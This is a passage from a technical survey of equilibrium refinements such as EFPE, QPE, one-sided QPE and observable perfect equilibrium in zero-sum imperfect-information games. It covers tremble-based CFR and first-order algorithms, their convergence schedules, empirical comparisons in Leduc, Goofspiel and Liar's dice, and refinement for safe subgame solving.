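The drawback of trembles is higher exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who responds optimally. At first, exploitability fell about as fast with trembles as without. With trembles, it then leveled off, sooner for larger ξ, while plain CFR+ kept improving. Trembles therefore add almost no exploitability if the user stops before that point.

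The refinement measure evaluates a player's actions only against the strategy that the opponent actually uses, so it can miss weakly dominated actions. In the three-card game from the first section, the weakly dominated call with the ace has a measured regret of zero if Player II always folds to a raise. A low score is good evidence of sequential rationality, but it does not show that a strategy is close to an EFPE.

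### The same trembles in a first-order method

Like CFR, first-order methods can use trembles. They treat the search for an equilibrium as an optimization problem and use its gradients. Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique, for example, adds a smoothing term to each player's best-response problem so that the best response is unique and changes gradually with the opponent's strategy. The method reduces the smoothing over time. Its guaranteed error after T iterations is proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for CFR.

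Kroer and colleagues enforce the minimum probability ξ by rescaling. At an information set with n actions, they multiply the payoffs by 1 − nξ and compute the ordinary smoothed response. They then multiply the resulting probabilities by 1 − nξ and add ξ to each. The error still falls in proportion to 1/T, but it is now the distance from equilibrium in the perturbed game.

In five-rank Leduc, as with perturbed CFR+, the largest information-set regret was about two orders of magnitude lower than without trembles, and the best range for ξ was the same. The benefit thus seems to come from the trembles and not from something specific to CFR.

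### Why a fixed tremble may give the wrong answer

Both methods keep ξ fixed, so more iterations bring them closer to an equilibrium of the perturbed game, which need not be near any EFPE. In the small linear program from the previous section, the move x₁ has an expected payoff of 10ε² − ε and is optimal only for ε above 1/10. If the prize after a double mistake is 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 1/1,000. A run with ξ = 0.005, which worked well in Leduc, would then settle on x₁, the wrong move, however long it continued.

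The objection applies when ξ is only a computational device for finding the limit, not when it is a real error rate.

One remedy is to shrink the trembles during the run, which both 2017 papers suggest but leave open. The set of permitted strategies would then grow over time, and the existing convergence proofs do not cover this case. If the trembles shrink too fast, the strategies may not converge to a refinement, and if they shrink too slowly, progress stalls as before.

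### Letting a regularizer vanish faster than the trembles

In *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022), Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò gave the first iterative algorithm proven to converge to an exact EFPE. They published a revised version as *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (2024).

A perturbed game can have many equilibria, and the set of equilibria can jump or branch as ε shrinks, so an algorithm has no single path to follow. One method addresses this by adding a regularizer, a term that rewards each player for spreading probability evenly. The regularizer is built from the sum of (w(a) − ε)·log(w(a) − ε) over the actions at an information set, where w(a) is the probability of action a, and a factor 1/λ sets its strength. The logarithm is undefined when w(a) is below ε, so every action automatically keeps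 its minimum probability. For every λ and ε, the modified game has exactly one equilibrium, which changes smoothly with both parameters. This is also an approximate equilibrium of the ordinary perturbed game, with an error proportional to 1/λ.

Both ε and 1/λ must go to zero, and the order matters. Bernasconi and colleagues show this with a simultaneous-move game. The entries of its payoff matrix are Player 1's payoffs, which Player 2 tries to minimize.

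| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Center | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Center is always better than Bottom for Player 1, who therefore plays Bottom only by mistake. Player 2 loses the same amount with Left as with Right against Top and Center, but against Bottom loses 0.6 with Left and only 0.2 with Right. In the only EFPE, Player 2 therefore plays Middle with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. But if the trembles vanish before the regularization does, only the regularizer determines how probability is split between Left and Right, and it gives each 1/6. The limit is a Nash equilibrium in which Player 2 sometimes plays Left, a weakly dominated action.

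For Left to disappear in the limit, the regularizer's weight 1/λ must shrink faster than ε. If we write each probability as its minimum ε plus an excess, the excess for Right in the equilibrium of the modified game is at least e^(0.2λε) times the excess for Left, so Left disappears if λε grows without bound. When an action is better only after two mistakes, its advantage is of order ε², and 1/λ must shrink faster than ε².

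The 2022 version accordingly requires 1/λ < ε^d for a sufficiently large d. The 2024 version requires 1/λ to stay below some function μ(ε). The proof shows that this function exists but does not specify it. A user therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether a given schedule is fast enough for a particular game.

The algorithm works in phases. Each phase fixes λ and ε and takes steps toward the unique equilibrium of the resulting modified game. The next phase is longer and starts from that result. Each step needs only one pass up the tree, with a simple formula at each information set. With a suitable schedule, the last strategies converge to an EFPE, so they don't need to be averaged over the run. Exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/√T. No such rate is known for the distance to an EFPE, and finding one would require solving a problem that is open even for games with simultaneous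 moves.

Bernasconi and colleagues ran ten million iterations on small games, the largest being five-rank Leduc, with 390 information sets per player. They compared their algorithm with CFR and the excessive gap technique, each without trembles and with ε = 0.01 and 0.001. Their algorithm had the lowest average information-set regret in all five sequential games. In the game in the table, it came more than ten times closer to the EFPE than the other methods. The exploitability results were less consistent. Their algorithm's exploitability was about 100 times lower than that of the other methods in five-rank Leduc, but about 100 times higher than that of plain CFR in a version of rock-paper-scissors with extra early moves.

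These results deserve some caution because an average over information sets can hide a few bad ones, which the maximum used in 2017 would reveal. The tests also set λ = 1/ε², which grows too slowly for actions whose advantage depends on two mistakes. The printed schedule starts at ε = 1 and would leave ε near 0.4 after ten million iterations. Three actions cannot each have a probability of 0.4, so the actual settings must have been different, and the researchers did not release their code.

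### Adjusting the trembles during the run

Ren and colleagues return to CFR and reduce ε as the current strategy improves. Whenever the largest regret at any information set falls below a threshold δ, their algorithm multiplies both ε and δ by the same factor, for example one half. The algorithm also adds a term to each action's value that pulls the strategy toward a reference strategy. Every T iterations, the current strategy becomes the new reference. This damps the cycling that otherwise makes averaging necessary, so the algorithm can return its last strategy instead of the average.

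The largest test game was a version of Liar's Dice with 147,420 leaves. With ε fixed at 0.1, the regret fell quickly but exploitability stayed high. With ε fixed at 0.001, the regret fell slowly, and in three-card Goofspiel it did not fall at all. The adaptive version did well on both measures, and in Liar's Dice it brought the largest regret below 10⁻¹⁰. But the researchers tuned its parameters separately for each game, with T ranging from 1 to 200. They also ran the older fixed-tremble methods only at ε = 0.001, the value that had led to slow convergence in 2017.

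The proof is weaker than the experiments suggest, because it establishes convergence only for a fixed ε, and strictly only if every stage runs forever. The rule for reducing ε can also miss the advantages that trembles are supposed to reveal. Suppose an action gains one unit of payoff, but only if the opponent later makes a mistake that has probability ε. Ignoring this action adds only ε to the regret. In the tests, the regret threshold δ started at two to ten times ε and shrank at the same rate, so a strategy that always ignores the action could pass every threshold. A stricter rule would shrink δ faster than ε. Its measure of regret would also have to exclude the payoff that the player loses through their own forced mistakes, since that loss is of order ε and would otherwise keep the regret above the threshold.

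## Refinements for an opponent who errs, and what they gain in tests

One-sided QPE leaves out the machine's own trembles, which makes it easier to compute than QPE. Researchers have used only artificial opponents to test how much refinements of any kind gain in play.

### Trembles for one player only

Formally, for a given ε, the human gives every action positive probability and follows the QPE rule at each information set, while the machine plays an ordinary best response. A one-sided QPE is a limit of such pairs of strategies as ε goes to zero. Farina and Sandholm prove that every one-sided QPE is a Nash equilibrium and that every two-player zero-sum game of perfect recall has one.

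Let x be the machine's strategy and y the human's. Each of the human's sequences σ has the minimum weight ℓ(σ) = ε^|σ|, and the machine's sequences have no minimum. Duality then gives the program

maximize (Aℓ)ᵀx + (f₂ − F₂ℓ)ᵀv  subject to  F₂ᵀv ≤ Aᵀx,  F₁x = f₁,  x ≥ 0.

The constraints are those of the plain Nash program. The objective can be rearranged as

f₂ᵀv + ℓᵀ(Aᵀx − F₂ᵀv).

The first term is the plain Nash objective. The bracket has one entry for each of the human's sequences, equal to what the machine gains if the last action of that sequence is a mistake and the human plays well afterwards. As ε shrinks, the second term only affects the choice among Nash strategies, favoring those that gain more from mistakes.

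In the game of Black and White from the first section, suppose White is the machine and plays r with probability p. White gains 1 + 5p if Black plays b by mistake and 2 + 4p if Black plays c. The objective is −1 + ε(3 + 9p), which is highest at p = 1, so White plays r.

Because ε appears only in the objective, the set of feasible solutions never changes. If the stability test rejects a basis, that basis is still feasible at the next, smaller ε, so the solver can start from it instead of searching for a feasible starting point. The test only needs to check the reduced costs, which are polynomials in ε. A stable basis gives an x that does not depend on ε, so taking the limit is trivial. The ratio 0/0 can still occur, but only at positions that the machine's own moves rule out, which it never reaches if it makes no mistakes.

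Farina and Sandholm measured these times:

| Game | Leaves | Player | One-sided QPE | QPE | EFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 1 | 8.4 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| | | 2 | 17 s | 39 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Liar's dice | 147,420 | 1 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| | | 2 | 28 s | 2 min | 10 min 25 s |
| Libratus endgame | 21.6 million | 1 | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |
| | | 2 | 10 min 14 s | 11 min 52 s | failed |

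The reported speed-up over QPE is roughly four to five times. That holds for Liar's dice, but the speed-up for Player 2 is only about 2.2 times in Leduc and 1.2 times in the endgame. In the endgame the main benefit was numerical stability, since one-sided QPE was the only refinement the solver found for both players. Refined strategies still took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as unrefined ones.

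One-sided QPE is unsuitable for general-sum games because empty threats can persist in it. Suppose the machine can play a, which gives it 0 and the human 2, or b, after which the human chooses between r, which gives each player 1, and l, which gives each player −1. If the human threatens to answer b with l, the machine's best move is a. The threat is empty because carrying it out would hurt the human too. EFPE and QPE exclude it because the machine sometimes trembles to b, and the human then strictly prefers r. In a one-sided QPE the machine never trembles, so the human loses nothing by making the threat. The machine then gets 0 when it could have had 1. Zero-sum games have no such threats because no outcome hurts both players.

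### Mistakes the machine has seen

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that one-sided QPE still assumes too many mistakes. Game theory treats players as rational unless there is evidence to the contrary. An irrational bet is evidence only about that bet, but one-sided QPE makes the opponent tremble at every other move as well. Observable perfect equilibrium requires only that the opponent make the observed moves with probability at least ε, summed over the opponent's possible private information. The machine computes a new strategy after each observation.

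The program is

maximize f₂ᵀv + εw  subject to  F₂ᵀv + wc ≤ Aᵀx,  F₁x = f₁,  x ≥ 0,  w ≥ 0,

where c marks the opponent's sequences that fit the observations. The constraint keeps w at or below the machine's gain from each marked sequence. So observable perfect equilibrium maximizes the smallest of these gains, whereas the program for one-sided QPE maximizes a weighted sum of the gains from all mistakes.

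Ganzfried illustrates the difference with a small poker game. Player 1 receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, both players put in $0.50, and Player 1 bets $0, $1 or $2. Player 2 cannot see the hand and calls or folds. In equilibrium Player 1 never bets $1, and Player 2 may call such a bet with any probability α between 1/2 and 2/3. Betting $1 lowers Player 1's expected payoff by 2/3 − α with the winning hand and by 2α − 1 with the losing hand. The smaller of these losses is largest at α = 5/9, where both equal 1/9, and only this value gives an observable perfect equilibrium. EFPE, QPE and one-sided QPE allow every α in the interval, because their definitions let either mistake be more likely than the other.

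Farina and Sandholm's program picks a single answer. It gives both mistakes the same minimum, so it maximizes (2/3 − α) + (2α − 1) = α − 1/3, which gives α = 2/3. Player 2 then gains 1/3 from a mistaken bet with the losing hand and nothing from one with the winning hand. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average gain is 1/6, compared with 1/9 from observable perfect equilibrium, so Ganzfried's concept is more cautious but not always more profitable.

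Observable perfect equilibrium also does not account for mistakes the opponent has yet to make. In the three-card poker game from the first section, Player II's bet is part of equilibrium play, so observing it adds no restriction. The concept therefore permits the weakly dominated call with the ace, whereas one-sided QPE requires a raise. Ganzfried proves that an observable perfect equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, but reports no tests of the concept in play.

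### Tests against imperfect opponents

Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý made the broadest comparison of refinements in their 2014 paper, *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*. They tested undominated, quasi-perfect and normal-form proper strategies alongside a plain Nash strategy computed with the sequence-form program. They used six-card Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel with hidden bids, and randomly generated games in which each player moves three times. For every opponent, they also computed the highest and lowest payoffs that any Nash strategy could earn.

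The tests used three kinds of opponent. Two came from stopping algorithms early, one from CFR and the other from Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many games. The third was quantal response, a model of human error in which an action with expected payoff u has a probability proportional to e^(λu). At λ = 0 this opponent plays at random, and as λ grows, mistakes that greatly reduce its expected payoff become rare.

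In Leduc, all the refined strategies beat the plain Nash strategy, and in most tests they came close to the best payoff any Nash strategy could get. They differed little from one another, with the largest gap in Leduc about 0.00006 antes per game against CFR, 0.008 against tree search and 0.03 against quantal response. They had clear room for improvement only against tree search in Goofspiel, which chose the right moves but mixed them in the wrong proportions. None of the refinements accounts for that kind of error.

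Čermák and colleagues conclude that an undominated strategy is enough in practice, since it performs about as well as QPE and is much easier to compute. They tested a particular undominated strategy, which probably explains why it avoided the absurd play that the first section showed undominated strategies can allow. One linear program finds the value of the game, and a second picks the Nash strategy that earns the most against an opponent who moves uniformly at random. A random opponent reaches every position, so responding well to past mistakes also increases the strategy's expected payoff. In the extended version of Guess-the-Ace, for example, a random Player I gives the second gift equally often after either answer, so this method picks "no". The result therefore supports using this strategy, but it doesn't show that every undominated strategy is good enough. Optimizing against a random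 opponent also explains why the undominated strategy did best against quantal response at small λ.

In 2021, Farina and Sandholm ran a test on larger games. They ran CFR for 10,000 iterations and used its intermediate strategies as opponents. Against each, they compared a one-sided QPE strategy with the Nash strategies returned by two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX. They plot the gains as a percentage of the absolute value of the game. Judging by the scales of the plots, the gains were on the order of 100% in 13-rank Leduc and Liar's dice. In the Libratus endgame, they reached hundreds of percent for Player 1 and tens of percent for Player 2. In Goofspiel, they were at most about 1%, but the opponents there were far less exploitable.

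These percentages can make small gains look large. In the 2014 version of Leduc, the game's value is only about 0.08 antes, so a gain of 100% would be less than a tenth of an ante per hand. CPLEX's endgame strategies were also numerically flawed, so Gurobi is the better comparison there.

In Liar's dice, the unrefined strategies sometimes earned more than one-sided QPE against opponents whose exploitability was up to about three times the value of the game. A solver that ignores refinements can, by luck, still return a strategy that handles mistakes well, so the measured gain from refinement depends partly on which Nash strategy the solver found. The 2014 study reduces this problem by reporting the best and worst Nash payoffs.

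No people played in either study. Quantal response is a model of human error, and CFR stopped before it converges makes an algorithm's mistakes. Farina and Sandholm call their experiment a "smoke test" and say that it does not prove an advantage against humans. They also leave open how one-sided QPE compares with undominated strategies in large games. Given the 2014 results, that comparison matters more than another comparison with unrefined play.

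### Re-solving part of a game during play

Against a perfect opponent, refining an exact Nash strategy gains nothing, because every Nash strategy already secures the value of the game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ondřej Kubíček, Viliam Lisý and Tuomas Sandholm, January 2026) shows that refinements can still improve a strategy produced by subgame solving, even against such an opponent. In this technique, which Libratus relied on, a program first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and then re-solves the part it has reached during play.

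With hidden information, the probability of each position in the subgame is unknown because it depends on how the opponent has played so far. Unsafe solving assumes that the opponent followed the blueprint, and the new strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint as a result. A gadget game removes this assumption by adding a choice for the opponent before the subgame begins. In the standard version, the resolving gadget, the opponent can either enter the subgame or leave with a fixed payoff at each of their information sets. The payoff is what an optimal opponent would have earned from there against the blueprint. In any Nash equilibrium of the gadget game, the program's strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, though in some of these equilibria it is no improvement either.

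A variant of matching pennies shows why. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 either guesses, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2, the value of the game, by guessing each side half the time. Suppose Player 1's blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. It earns 0 on average against heads and −1/2 against tails, so these are Player 1's payoffs if Player 2 leaves the gadget game.

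Player 2 has no reason to enter if Player 1's new strategy does at least as well as the blueprint against each side. The even guess meets this condition, but so does the blueprint. Player 1's strategy doesn't affect the payoff once Player 2 leaves, so both strategies belong to equilibria with the same value. In the real game, which has no exit, an optimal Player 2 holds the blueprint to −1/2, an exploitability of 1, while the even guess has an exploitability of 0.

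This is the problem of unreached positions again, but here the gadget causes it. Even a perfectly rational opponent may reach the subgame in the real game but avoid it in the gadget game. The proposed refinement, gadget game sequential equilibrium, therefore adds trembles only to the opponent's choices in the gadget. Each of these choices must have a probability of at least ε times a chosen weight, called its prior, as ε goes to zero.

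In the example, Player 2 now sometimes enters with heads and sometimes with tails. Forfeiting loses against both, so Player 1 stops doing it. However, the refinement doesn't rule out every exploitable strategy. With equal priors, always guessing heads earns Player 1 as much in the gadget game as the even guess, but its exploitability in the real game is 1/2. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which guarantees only that for every Nash equilibrium of the gadget game, some refined equilibrium does at least as well at each of the opponent's starting information sets, not that every refined equilibrium is better than every unrefined one.

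The linear program resembles the one for one-sided QPE. It keeps the Nash constraints and maximizes (f₂ + εp)ᵀv, where p contains the priors. To test stability, it is enough to solve the program at a small ε and check whether the solution is still optimal at ε = 0. This works because the gadget program's objective is linear in ε, so a solution that is optimal at both values is optimal everywhere between them. The same test would wrongly accept x₁ = 1 in the example with 10ε² − ε from the section on exact computation. The CFR version applies the 2017 method of Farina and colleagues only to the decisions that the gadget adds.

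The experiments used five-card Goofspiel, Leduc and a small version of Liar's dice. For each game, the researchers took 25 blueprints from successive stages of CFR and generated another 20 at random. They tried uniform priors and priors based on how often the opponent's blueprint reaches each information set, then measured the exploitability of the whole strategy after re-solving. In some cases, refinement cut exploitability by more than half compared with ordinary CFR or the ordinary linear program, which is a gain against rational opponents too.

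The size of the gain varied between games. With the resolving gadget and blueprint priors, the improvement over unrefined solving was statistically significant in Leduc (p = 0.0002) and in Goofspiel after one move (p = 0.0006), but not in Goofspiel after two moves (p = 0.56) or in Liar's dice (p = 0.68). These p-values seem to come from a test that doesn't pair results from the same blueprint, so it could miss small but consistent gains. With a prior, CFR needed more iterations to converge, but stopping it early gave results no worse than using no prior. The refined strategies were at least as good as those from unsafe solving, which lacks the safety guarantee.

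A second type of gadget, max-margin, lets the opponent pick one starting information set, so that the program maximizes its smallest improvement over the blueprint. In the pennies example, it makes Player 1 guess heads 3/4 of the time, because the blueprint did better against heads and the program tries to improve equally on both sides. This strategy has an exploitability of 1/4, even though many researchers considered max-margin strictly better. In the experiments, max-margin often did better than the resolving gadget without a prior, but benefited less from adding one.

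Choosing among equilibria cannot help if the gadget has only one. In rock-paper-scissors, a blueprint that always plays rock earns the maximum of 1 against scissors. The new strategy must also earn 1 against scissors, so it must always play rock and remains fully exploitable.

The safety guarantee also requires the program to solve the gadget game accurately. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (August 2026), Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm replaced the solver with a neural network that continues training during play. With the resolving gadget, this improved weak blueprints substantially but made the strongest ones in Goofspiel and Leduc slightly more exploitable. They attribute the loss to noisy estimates and to stopping before the network had converged. They also think the gadget did well with weak blueprints partly because their learning algorithm naturally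 keeps every action's probability above zero, which has an effect similar to trembles.
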